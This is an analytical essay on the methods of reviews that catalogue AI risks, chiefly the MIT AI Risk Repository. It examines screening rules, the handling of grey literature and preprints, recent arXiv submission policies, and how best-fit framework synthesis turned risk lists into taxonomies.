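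The Repository team included the paper and then coded it under one of its 24 subdomains. The single code is weak evidence for excluding the paper, because the team could have created separate subdomains for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and the paper would then have covered three. Whether a document covers "one category" depends on how finely the categories are divided, and the purpose of this review was to work out the categories. The same reasoning might even justify including Ferrara's survey, since bias from training data and bias from human decisions are different problems.

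Reviewers could reduce the ambiguity by choosing an existing list of categories before they screen and requiring a document to cover at least two of them. Two teams would then agree more often on which documents to include. But the rule would tend to exclude documents about new risks, which may not fit any existing category.

Slattery and colleagues checked whether their screeners agreed, but their checks are weak evidence about cases like Hammond's. Before screening, two people judged the same 23 randomly selected records and agreed on 21 (91%). Fewer than one in a hundred records from the database search ended up in the review, so this sample probably contained no eligible framework, and the agreement was mostly about obvious rejections. At the full-text stage, one person read all 91 documents and a second person checked 10% of them, about nine at most, and agreed every time. Two people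 who disagreed on a quarter of all documents would still agree on nine in a row about 8% of the time.

### Rules added after registration

The team added its rules about single categories and sources of risk after registering the protocol. In a medical review, a late change like this is worrying because reviewers may already know what the trials found. Suppose a treatment looks useless when they pool ten trials, but effective when they leave out the three that offered fewer than eight sessions. They could add a rule requiring at least eight sessions and argue that shorter treatment is inadequate. The rule might be sensible, but readers can't tell whether the reviewers would have adopted it if the short trials had shown a benefit.

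Reviewers of AI risk frameworks have no treatment effect to improve, so they are less tempted to skew their results, but their inclusion rules can still affect which risks look common and which look neglected. Slattery and colleagues explain that they added the two rules to retain only the most relevant documents. Screening probably turned up many narrow papers and the team probably wanted a manageable set, but they still relied on their own judgement of which documents were most relevant.

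Even when the two rules are disclosed, readers don't know what difference they made. Readers would need a list of the documents that the team rejected under those two rules alone or, better, the main percentages calculated with and without those documents. This need not take much work for documents that reached the full-text stage, since the team had already read them and rejected at most 48.

The rule about sources of risk also leaves a lot to the screener's judgment. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, by Steimers and Schneider, is one of the team's four key papers. Another included document, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, has both of the things the rule excludes in its title. It covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document in the Repository. The team was surely right to keep it,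 and the wording allows this, because the rule excludes only documents that discuss sources "at a high level of abstraction". But another team using the same rule could easily have excluded it.

The single-category rule may have loosened over time. In the first version of the Repository, documents covered between 2 and 16 subdomains. Two later additions, Hammond's paper and Coghlan and Parker's paper on harm to animals, each cover only one. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), two people screened the original database results, whereas at least one reviewer screens each later suggestion. In the same update, the Initiative promises a public record of the decisions, which would help readers see whether the standard has changed. The rule about specific tools should also be monitored, since the Initiative has added a taxonomy based on 135 real incidents with chatbots,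 which are a wider class than DALL-E but a much narrower one than AI.

### A review with different rules

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) asked how academics describe systemic risks from AI, meaning threats large enough to affect whole societies or economies, so a document did not have to propose a classification. An article about a single risk was eligible if the risk was large enough. They accepted journal articles, reports, working papers and conference papers, as well as the dissertations and book chapters that the Repository team excluded. They rejected blogs, newspapers, podcasts and other non-academic sources, and documents not in English.

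Uuk and colleagues found 1,781 documents in their search, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, then checked 112 documents in full and included 86. That is about one in 17 of the records screened, whereas the first version of the Repository included about one in 400 of the records it started with. From the 86 documents, Uuk and colleagues identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk.

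They also published the titles of the 26 documents that they rejected at the last stage, with a reason for each:

- 16 did not discuss or describe risks.
- Four did not discuss large-scale risks.
- Three did not focus on AI.
- Two had no full text that the team could find.
- One, a piece on the International Monetary Fund's view of generative AI in financial services, "was not academic".

The last exclusion follows from the research question, though a policymaker might well want to know what the IMF thinks.

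A list like this is more useful than the counts in a flow diagram because readers can disagree with particular decisions. *When Brain Computer Interfaces Pose an Existential Risk* was rejected on the grounds that it did not discuss large-scale risks, although an existential risk is a large-scale risk. The team may have meant large-scale risks from AI, in which case the stated reason is wrong even if the decision is right. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* was rejected for not discussing risks, although many readers would count a failure mode as a risk.

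The reviews by Uuk's team and the Repository team have some authors in common, but only four documents appear in both: McLean's review of artificial general intelligence, Shelby's taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, a literature review by Meek and colleagues, and a survey of long-term impacts by Clarke and Whittlestone. Eligibility rules probably explain much of the small overlap, but the searches also differed. Uuk and colleagues included Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which seems to be just the kind of document the Repository team was looking for. The Repository's search string had no term for "classification", so its screeners may never have seen it.

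The two teams also distinguish risks from their sources differently. Uuk and colleagues list dangerous races to develop AI as a source of risk, while in the Repository, competition between developers is a type of risk with its own subdomain. If reviewers who have worked together disagree about this, others will find it difficult to consistently apply a rule that excludes documents about "sources of risk".

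### When a low count reflects the rules

In the first version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues described some subdomains as "relatively underexplored", including competitive dynamics (1% of risk entries) and the welfare and rights of AI systems (less than 1%). They also suggested that academics use the Repository to find research gaps.

But researchers may have explored these subjects in papers that the team's rules excluded. Judging by their titles alone, three of the 86 documents in Uuk's review are about AI races, and a screener could reject all three from the Repository for covering only one category of risk. Slattery and colleagues themselves cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), a long report that can't count towards the Repository's total because it covers only AI welfare.

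The rule against single-sector documents can have the same effect. Four of the documents in Uuk's review have "finance" or "financial" in their titles, and its taxonomy lists instability in the financial system under economic risks. None of the Repository's 24 subdomains is specifically about financial instability. However, Uuk's review may make financial risks look more prominent than they are in the wider AI literature, because one of its search terms, "systemic risk", is a standard term in finance. It may also make harms to individuals look rare, because the team excluded documents that did not discuss large-scale risks.

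Dropping the Repository's single-category rule would not fix this. Fairness alone has an enormous specialist literature, and if all of it were included, the percentages would mostly reflect how many people work on each subject. Including only one or two specialist papers would change little. AI welfare appears in two of the 72 documents counted, and one more paper would raise its share from 3% to 4%.

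The percentages measure how often broad lists of AI risks include a given risk. This is useful to know because a regulator who relies on general frameworks will rarely come across AI welfare, however much specialists have written about it. Before calling a subject neglected by researchers, a reviewer should search for it separately, without requiring documents to propose a classification.

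## How are preprints, government reports and company documents handled?

Uuk and colleagues rejected a piece on the International Monetary Fund because it wasn't academic. Slattery and colleagues had no such rule, and the 74 documents in their AI Risk Repository consist of 25 peer-reviewed articles, 8 conference papers, 26 preprints and 15 reports.

Preprints and reports are grey literature. The *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010), a tool for judging such documents, defines grey literature as material that governments, academics, business and industry produce but that is "not controlled by commercial publishers". This definition, which comes from a 1999 conference in Washington, also covers conference papers and would make 66% of the Repository grey. Slattery and colleagues use a simpler test, counting a document as grey if it is not peer-reviewed, which gives about 55%. The simpler test suits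 the field better because computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences.

Governments decide which AI risks to regulate, and companies decide which ones to test for. They set out these decisions in their own documents, which they have little reason to submit to a journal. A review that excludes these documents therefore misses the lists of risks that people are most likely to act on.

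Preprints are fairly easy to find because reviewers can search preprint servers much like databases. Government and company documents have no equivalent server. The Repository's database search covered Scopus and seven preprint servers, so most of the 15 reports probably came from reference lists and recommendations. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health* (2016) adds the category "grey information" for knowledge too informal to count as grey literature. Posts on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, would be an example.

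### How Jobin and colleagues searched without a database

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) wanted to know whether the AI ethics guidelines that companies and public bodies had begun to issue agreed with one another. Nobody kept a single database of these guidelines, so the team adapted a search protocol from PRISMA and piloted it before collecting any data. It had five steps:

1. They went through four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines. These led to 68 documents, of which 30 were eligible. Removing duplicates left 27.
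2. They ran six Google searches: "AI principles", "AI guidelines" and "ethical AI", then the same three with "artificial intelligence" written out. They opened the first 30 results of each search and found 10 new documents directly, plus 3 through articles that mentioned them.
3. They opened results 31 to 200 of each search, 1,020 links in all, and looked only for the principles themselves. This added 15 documents.
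4. They read every eligible document and its reference list for mentions of others, and continued until nothing new turned up. This added 17.
5. They watched for new publications while they analysed the documents, until 23 April 2019. This added 12.

The review included 84 documents. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, be in one of five languages, refer to AI or a related idea in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. Companies issued 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, and academic and research institutions only nine, so a Scopus search would have missed most of the 84.

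The third step was useful, though it looks tedious. The first 180 links produced 13 documents, or one in 14. The next 1,020 produced 15, or one in 68. More than half of the documents the team found through Google were therefore below the 30th result, where a reviewer using a cap like Hagendorff's would not have looked. Citation searching might have found some of those 15 later, but a team can't count on that with company web pages, which often cite nothing.

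Scholarly databases don't index guidelines, so Jobin and colleagues searched with Google instead. They concede that their retrieval was "inevitably less replicable and unbiased" than a database search. Google also personalises its results, so they logged out of their accounts, erased their cookies and history, and used private browsing. They used broad keywords and a long list of results to dilute any remaining personalisation.

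These precautions can't stop Google from changing its rankings over time. The four link pages are a bigger problem, because they supplied about a third of the final set and reflect their compilers' own choices about what to list. A second team could follow every step and still get a different set of documents. It could at least compare the two sets, because Jobin and colleagues published the title and issuer of all 84 documents. For grey literature, a complete list of included documents is often more useful than an exact description of the search.

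### What a peer-reviewed search finds instead

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, and finished on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy".

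This search produced 2,666 papers. Snowball sampling, a citation search that started from 11 influential works on AI safety, added 117. After the removal of papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use, 383 remained.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in the papers they reviewed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning that a system performs badly when its data contain errors or unusual cases, followed by lack of monitoring. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it and what happens when a system can modify its own code. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people should stop treating it as a field devoted to existential risk.

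The review's choice of sources accounts for some of this result. The review acknowledges that AI safety research often appears first on arXiv, that snowballing recovers only part of this research, and that its search left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers who worry about existential risk publish a lot of their work on arXiv and these two forums.

The search terms also favour papers on noise and outliers. Statisticians call a method "robust" if outliers have little effect on it, so the word brings in papers on classifying data with noisy labels. The rule about motivation should have removed papers not motivated by safety, yet noise and outliers still ranked first. It is hard to tell how much of this ranking comes from the focus on peer-reviewed work and how much from one search term. Running the same query on arXiv and comparing the mix of risks would help to separate the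 two effects.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have ample evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature on practical safety problems exists, but much weaker evidence about how common each concern is in the field as a whole. The Repository has the opposite bias because it includes preprints and whatever experts recommend. A strict peer-review rule would have cut it to about 33 documents and removed all 15 reports.

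### Should better sources count for more?

Requiring peer review is a crude way to grade documents, because it excludes everything that hasn't passed it. A systematic review can instead include grey literature and appraise it. Tyndall, of Flinders University in Australia, designed AACODS for this purpose, a checklist named after its six criteria. The reviewer answers yes, no or unsure to a set of questions under each criterion.

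| Criterion | Typical questions | What happens with AI risk documents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the author or organisation reputable and expert? | A leading AI company passes easily, even when it writes about its own products |
| Accuracy | Is there a stated method? Has anyone peer-reviewed the document? | A list with no stated method does badly, even if every risk on it is real |
| Coverage | Does the document state its limits? | A taxonomy for language models passes if it makes that limit clear |
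| Objectivity | Is the author's standpoint clear? Is the presentation balanced? | A campaign group that declares its position may do better than a company that doesn't |
| Date | Is there a clear date? Does the bibliography include key recent work? | An undated web page is a strong concern |
| Significance | Does the document add something unique? Has it influenced others? | An obscure framework can pass for originality and a derivative one for influence |

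Tyndall also tells reviewers to appraise unpublished studies with the same tools as published ones. A preprint that reports an experiment therefore needs the usual tool for experiments, while AACODS suits reports and policy documents, which Tyndall treats as expert opinion.

The checklist has no total score or pass mark, and Tyndall describes significance as a value judgement. A reviewer who wanted to turn the answers into weights would have to invent the arithmetic. (Tyndall's earlier conference paper, *How Low Can You Go?*, was an attempt to work towards a hierarchy of grey literature, which is closer to what weighting requires.)

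Jobin and colleagues, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and Slattery and colleagues don't report a quality score for their sources. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, counting Google's web page of principles and a 183-page House of Lords report as one document each.

This seems wrong, and there is a decent case for weighting frameworks by how carefully they were developed. The percentages in these reviews count every published framework equally, whether it drew on two years of interviews with engineers or was written in an afternoon with a chatbot. If 40% of frameworks mention a risk, a regulator would like to know how carefully those frameworks were developed.

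Appraisal mostly measures how well someone classified the risks, which is only loosely related to whether the harms will happen. New risks tend to appear in preprints before journals, so weighting by peer review would make them look rarer when readers most need to know about them. The authority criterion favours well-known organisations, including companies with a commercial interest in which risks regulators take seriously.

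The choice of weights would also be arbitrary. With weights, the share of documents that cover a risk becomes

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of document $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the document covers the risk and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the Repository's 33 articles and conference papers each had a weight of 1, and its 41 preprints and reports each had a weight of ½. A risk that appears in five of the 74 documents has an unweighted share of 7%. If all five are grey, weighting lowers this to 5%, and if all five are peer-reviewed, it raises it to 9%. With a weight of ¼ for grey literature, the figures become 3% and 12%. Nothing in the documents can tell a reviewer which weight is right.

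Reviewers would do better to leave the counts unweighted, publish their checklist answers next to each document, and report separate percentages for peer-reviewed and grey sources. Readers who want weights could then choose their own. Grading the evidence for each risk entry would be even more useful, since one document can contain both measured and hypothetical harms. In Hammond's paper on multi-agent risks, an experiment supports the example of blocked traffic, but not all of the other risks listed have one. Grading entries would take more work than grading documents, because the Repository has 1,725 entries and only 74 documents.

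### Documents that change or disappear

Readers can check a reviewer's decisions only if they can see the text the reviewer saw. This is rarely a problem with journal articles, but organisations can rewrite a web page at any time. Google published its AI principles in 2018 with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and dropped that list in 2025. Jobin and colleagues consulted the page in February 2019, so anyone who visits it now to check the review's coding will read a different text.

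At least five of the 84 documents have titles that mark them as drafts, discussion papers or first attempts, such as Japan's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* and Britain's *Initial code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology*.

Other documents disappear when an organisation closes or rebuilds its website. A library guide from Charles Darwin University warns that grey literature is not always archived, indexed or even published online. The library at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne advises researchers to note where and when they found each item. Jobin and colleagues did this for most of the web pages they cited. For a page by the Future Society, a non-profit, they cited a June 2018 copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Their reference for the guidelines of Tieto, a Finnish company, gives only a title and a year, so readers may not be able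 to find the same text if the company changes or removes it.

A document may change after its access date, so readers need a saved copy to see the text the reviewers used. The safest routine is to save each document on the day of extraction, ask the Wayback Machine to archive the page, and publish the original and archived addresses with the date. This takes a few minutes per document, so a review of 74 documents can reasonably be expected to do it.

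Preprints are easier to track because arXiv numbers each version and keeps the old ones. A preprint can have many versions, since arXiv limits replacements only after the fifth, and then to one a week. Reviewers should record the version number and decide in the protocol which version to use, such as the latest one available on the search date. They also need a rule for successive editions of a report. Jobin and colleagues, for example, counted two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineering association IEEE, as separate documents.

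The Repository's own paper shows why version numbers matter. Its percentages changed as the team added documents, so a citation without a date could support either the old figure or the new one. Likewise, the page numbers in the Repository's database help only readers who have the same version of the source.

### What arXiv's new rules mean for reviewers

arXiv is one of the main places where AI researchers post preprints, and it has tightened its rules several times since the Repository team searched it in April 2024. The most important change for reviews of AI risk came on 31 October 2025. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and they had passed peer review. 404 Media quoted arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers fast and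 easy to write, especially papers without new results.

arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an old rule. The Decoder reported that review and position papers had never been an official content type and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those about the social impacts of technology, are exempt.

The exemption doesn't help reviewers of AI risk frameworks much, because some of the documents they want are surveys. The Repository includes *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* and *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, for example. A computer scientist who writes a similar survey today has to wait for acceptance, which can take many months, or post it somewhere else. Stanford's library has invited Stanford authors to deposit their review and position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository. Other surveys may end up on company websites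 or smaller servers.

Reviewers who search arXiv will therefore find these surveys later than they used to and miss some entirely. A reviewer who counts frameworks by year could mistake the resulting dip for a loss of interest in AI risk. The label "preprint" also becomes less informative, since a computer science survey that is new to arXiv should already have passed peer review. Reviewers who separate grey from peer-reviewed sources will have to check whether each source was peer reviewed.

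The second change applies to every category. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in only two papers a month and have three active submissions at a time, as Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that last month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

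The limit should affect fewer risk frameworks than the rule on reviews does, because hardly anyone writes three taxonomies in a month. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. The limit might help reviewers slightly if it discourages "salami papers", which Gault (2026) describes as several articles based on one study, because reviewers have to recognise and group such papers before counting anything.

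Reviewers should still expect far more reading than in 2024. Avasthi writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. If the Repository's search string still matched the same share of those submissions, a new search could return several times as many records per month from that category, and many of the extra records would probably be irrelevant. Stopping rules and the choice of search terms would then matter even more than in 2024.

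Moderation also delays papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks because a small share of authors submit many poor ones. Reviewers can deal with the delay fairly easily by repeating their search shortly before they publish.

Rules that keep some authors off arXiv are harder to correct for. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. A policy analyst who has written a good framework but knows no established arXiv author may publish it only on their employer's website.

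Other preprint servers also have gaps. SocArXiv, a social science server, turned away papers about AI models and the future of AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It made exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. A team that searches preprint servers should record each server's rules during the period the search covers, and should also search institutional repositories and the websites of organisations that publish on AI risk.

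## How does best-fit framework synthesis turn lists of risks into a taxonomy?

Reviewers turn a long list of extracted risks, such as the AI Risk Repository's 1,725 entries, into a taxonomy by deciding which entries belong together. They can take the categories from an existing classification (framework synthesis) or build them from the entries (thematic synthesis). Best-fit framework synthesis combines the two, and Slattery and colleagues used it for both of the Repository's taxonomies.

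### Using categories and building them

Framework synthesis comes from framework analysis, which Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed in the 1980s for research on policy questions. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, describes framework analysis as sorting material into a grid whose categories researchers can partly fix in advance. Reviewers later applied the same method to published studies. Coding is quick because the coder mostly chooses from a short list, but a coder with a fixed list can easily overlook ideas that aren't on it.

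Thomas and Harden (2008), in *Methods for the thematic synthesis of qualitative research in systematic reviews*, describe the opposite approach. They were reviewing eight studies of what children think about healthy eating. They had planned to sort the findings under their own questions about what helps or stops children eating well, but few findings addressed those questions directly, and they worried about imposing a structure that didn't fit. They put the questions aside and worked in three stages:

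1. Three reviewers coded the findings line by line and ended with 36 codes. One was "bad food = nice, good food = awful", which covered a report of children throwing away the healthy food they had been given and eating the crisps.
2. They grouped the codes into 12 descriptive themes, which stayed close to what the studies had reported.
3. They went beyond the studies to draw their own conclusions about how to promote fruit and vegetables, such as avoiding messages that focus on health warnings.

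Thematic synthesis lets reviewers find categories that nobody expected, but it is slow. Coding 74 documents about AI line by line takes much more work than coding eight studies that way.

### How Carroll and colleagues combined the two

Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, introduced the combined method because they had a deadline. They were reviewing what adults think about taking aspirin, vitamins and similar products to prevent bowel cancer. They searched for existing theories and found a model from a marketing project in Bolivia that described how women decide whether to take vitamin and mineral supplements. The population and products matched only partly, but the decision was similar. They used 14 themes from the model to code 20 papers from North America, Europe and Australia.

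Most of the material fitted the Bolivian model. Very little of it concerned cost or access, perhaps because the people in the 20 papers lived in richer countries. The theme "personal factors" was too vague to be useful, so the team divided it into themes such as health, age and past experience. They also added factors that the model lacked, such as the physical properties of the pills. The original model ran in one direction, from feeling a need to taking the product. The team changed this structure because the papers suggested that people who had side effects might go back and reconsider.

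At first, two of the reviewers sometimes coded the same passage under different themes. Their coding became more consistent only after the team wrote a definition of each theme.

Booth and Carroll (2015), in *How to build up the actionable knowledge base*, set out the method in seven steps:

1. Define the review question.
2. Search for the studies to review and, in parallel, for existing frameworks or theories that could supply the categories.
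3. Extract the basic details of each study, judge its quality, and break the chosen framework down into a list of themes.
4. Code the evidence against those themes.
5. Use thematic analysis to create new themes for any evidence that doesn't fit.
6. Combine the old and new themes into a revised framework.
7. Return to the evidence to work out how the themes relate to one another, and build a model from them.

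The method is called "best fit" because the framework only needs to be good enough to start from. In *Four framework synthesis approaches to using theory in knowledge production*, Brunton and Oliver examined 61 publications on framework synthesis and found that reviewers use the best-fit version when no existing theory matches their topic exactly. AI risk seems well suited to it, since the field has many partial classifications and no accepted theory.

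*"Best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) gives a second worked example, on programmes to help employees stop smoking. The reviewers found five papers with equally relevant models, so they merged all five. They then coded 15 studies and had to add six themes, all about employers' duties or the practical details of the programmes, which general theories of health behaviour barely cover. New themes therefore tend to appear where the starting framework has a gap, and reviewers can often predict the gap from the framework's original purpose.

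### The taxonomy of causes

Slattery and colleagues ran the synthesis twice, once for causes and once for harms, with a different starting framework each time.

The reviewers chose Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to classify the causes of risks. It was simple and comprehensive, it defined its categories well enough for coders, and its 116 citations made it the fifth most cited of the papers they had identified. Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI systems into eight pathways by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, because of their environment, or independently). Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, belongs to the "after deployment, on purpose" pathway.

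Before coding anything, the team split the "how" question into two variables, cause and intent. In Yampolskiy's scheme, only outsiders act "on purpose", and the team interpreted his "independently" as an internal, unintentional cause. Separate variables let coders also record harm that an AI system causes intentionally, and 51% of the entries about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones are coded this way.

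Three rounds of revision followed:

- In the first round, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing seemed to be part of it. They replaced it with "actor", which could be an AI system, a human, or something else (one paper mentioned aliens). They also moved "environment" out of the intent variable, since coders had used it only when there was no actor.
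- In the second round, two authors coded more entries and cut every variable to three options, two main ones and "other".
- In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the taxonomy. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity" and wrote better definitions of intent.

The final taxonomy classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. Only the timing variable is still close to Yampolskiy's version, so in this case the starting framework did not determine the result.

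### The taxonomy of harms

For harms the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Weidinger and colleagues (2022). It and two related papers were among the most cited in the review. It also had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories, many of which other taxonomies shared, and its authors had revised it over several publications. It has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
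- information hazards (mainly leaks of private information)
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Slattery and colleagues quote some entries to illustrate their coding. A coder who tried to place six of them in Weidinger's areas might get these results.

| Entry, shortened | Weidinger's area | Likely place in the final taxonomy |
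|---|---|---|
| An AI system infringes people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws | Information hazards | Privacy & security |
| Generative models need a lot of electricity, cooling water and rare metals | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & environmental harms |
| External tools create trust and privacy problems for applications built on language models | Information hazards, for the privacy part | Privacy & security |
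| The complex software used to develop language models could expose them to threats | None | Privacy & security, under a new security subdomain |
| "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" | None | AI system safety, failures & limitations |
| Language models should pay more attention to widely accepted social values | None | AI system safety, failures & limitations |

The first two entries fit easily, and the third fits partly. In the fourth, the model is the target, so the entry only slightly resembles Weidinger's malicious use category, which covers people who use a model to harm others. The fifth concerns whether a system keeps working when someone tries to trick it or when its data differ from its training data, and the sixth concerns a model's values. Weidinger's areas mostly describe what a language model's output does to people and society, so they have no obvious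 place for an entry about a flaw in the system itself.

Slattery and colleagues found the same gap when one author coded 100 entries. Among the entries that didn't fit the six existing areas, the most common concerned the safety, failures and vulnerabilities of AI systems. The team added a seventh area for technical and performance problems. It placed leftover entries about attacks on AI systems with privacy, and those about competition between developers and failures of governance under socioeconomic harms.

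| Stage | Entries coded | Areas | Subcategories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's taxonomy | n/a | 6 | 20 | n/a |
| After round one | 100 | 7 | 24 | New area for AI system capability and safety; new subcategories such as governance failure |
| After round two | Another 100 | 7 | 22 | Broader labels that cover more than language models; some subcategories merged |
| After round three | The remaining 577 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities separated from conflicting goals; short definitions added |
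| Current version | Entries from later documents | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

The published log of changes is unusually detailed, so readers can question individual decisions, but it has gaps. According to the log, the team added AI welfare in round two, but the round-one version already has a subcategory called "AI sentience and rights". The log also ends at 23 subcategories, before multi-agent risks appear, so readers can't see which entries prompted that addition or what alternatives the team considered.

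### When to stop revising

The team planned to keep revising the taxonomy until it could classify all relevant risks, and considered it complete after three rounds. In the current database, however, 219 entries (13%) are not classified in the taxonomy of harms because they were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

Leaving such entries out is reasonable, but it makes the stopping rule easier to satisfy than it sounds. When an entry doesn't fit, coders can either add a category or decide that the entry isn't a proper risk, and only adding a category counts as evidence that the taxonomy is incomplete. The database is public, so a reader could check the uncoded entries for a common theme that the team missed.

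Later additions give better evidence that the taxonomy was nearly complete. The three rounds covered 777 entries. The team has since added 948 more, from documents it hadn't seen when it built the taxonomy, and has needed only one new subdomain. This is a decent test, similar to Booth and Carroll's suggestion that reviewers build a framework on one part of their data and try it on the rest. But it tests only whether coders can find a place for new entries, and the seventh domain, "safety, failures & limitations", is broad enough to include almost anything that goes wrong with an AI system.

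### Departures from the health method

Health reviewers look for their starting framework in a separate search, with separate inclusion criteria, but the Repository team took both of its starting frameworks from the documents under review. This is somewhat circular, because a framework naturally fits its own entries. Weidinger's two related papers are also in the Repository, and the team used their descriptions to help write its coding rules, so three of the 74 documents were bound to fit well.

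The circularity is probably minor, and there is a precedent for it in health research. In *Barriers and enablers to guideline implementation strategies to improve obstetric care practice* (2016), Stokes, Shaw and colleagues planned to use the well-known SURE framework but dropped it because it fitted their studies poorly. They replaced it with a model they had found while searching for studies, and one of their nine included studies had used that model to interpret its findings.

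Choosing a framework partly by citation count is harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues looked for the closest match to the behaviour they were studying and merged the candidates when they found several good ones. *Assessing the acceptability of technological health innovations in sub-Saharan Africa*, a later health review, describes merging as the method's recommended approach when several models are relevant, rather than choosing one arbitrarily. Citation counts also change quickly. By November 2025, Yampolskiy's paper had 138 citations and ranked only 17th among the Repository's documents.

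A high citation count can also make a framework look like a better fit than it is. People who write a new list of AI risks often read the famous ones first, and some presumably borrow Weidinger's categories. Coders will then find that the new lists' entries fit Weidinger's areas, which may show that the areas are sensible or only that the later authors had read Weidinger.

The most important departure is in the kind of data used. Carroll and colleagues extracted only participants' own words and findings that a study's data clearly supported. They took these from the results sections and ignored the discussion sections, which they expected to contain only interpretation. A risk entry is usually closer to interpretation, since it is an author's idea of how to divide up the subject. The Repository team added AI welfare with evidence that some authors had listed it, whereas health reviewers who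 add a theme have evidence that some people think or behave in a certain way.

The Repository also mostly stops at step six. Health reviewers go on to examine how their themes affect one another, such as when side effects make people reconsider a decision. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture interactions between risks. Stopping there is sensible for a reference database, but it leaves out interactions a regulator would like to know about, such as whether competition between developers makes security failures more likely.

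### Does the starting framework decide the result?

Six of the Repository's seven domains closely follow Weidinger's six areas, in the same order. A critic could reasonably say that the team reviewed 74 documents, including Weidinger's, and only added a catch-all category to Weidinger's areas.

That would misrepresent the lower level of the taxonomy. The table below counts how many of the 24 subdomains have a clear predecessor among Weidinger's 20 subcategories, based mainly on their names.

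| Weidinger's area | Final domain | Subdomains with a predecessor | New subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination & toxicity | 3 | 0 |
| Information hazards | Privacy & security | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors & misuse | 3 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | 1 | 1 |
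| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 4 | 2 |
| None | AI system safety, failures & limitations | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 13 | 11 |

Some of these matches are debatable. Weidinger's description of misinformation already mentions damage to society's shared knowledge, for example, so the "new" subdomain on the information ecosystem isn't entirely new. Still, nearly half of the subdomains came from other documents. Weidinger's framework strongly influenced the broad headings but had much less influence on the subdomains under them.

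Some of the inherited headings are awkward, which matters because people use them to organise reports and audits. "Malicious actors & misuse" describes who causes a harm and why, while "misinformation" describes the harm itself. Slattery and colleagues accept that AI-generated disinformation could belong in either domain. Weidinger's taxonomy needed a category for malicious use because it had no other way to record intent. The Repository records intent in a second taxonomy, of causes, which classes between 68% and 77% of the entries in each of the three malicious-use subdomains as intentional acts by humans. A team starting from scratch might have put disinformation with misinformation and recorded the intent only in the taxonomy of causes.

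AI welfare was also hard to place. The team put it in the safety domain on the grounds that "safety" could include keeping AI systems safe from humans, but few people who work on AI safety use the word that way. The team seems to have broadened the meaning of "safety" to fit in a topic that didn't belong there. It may, understandably, not have wanted to create an eighth domain for a subject covered by only two documents.

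Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens", which may separate the synthesis from the perspectives of the original papers. They justify using one on the grounds that it produces a coherent result sooner than analysing every entry from scratch. Speed doesn't reduce the risk, but it is a good reason to accept it in a field that moves as fast as AI.

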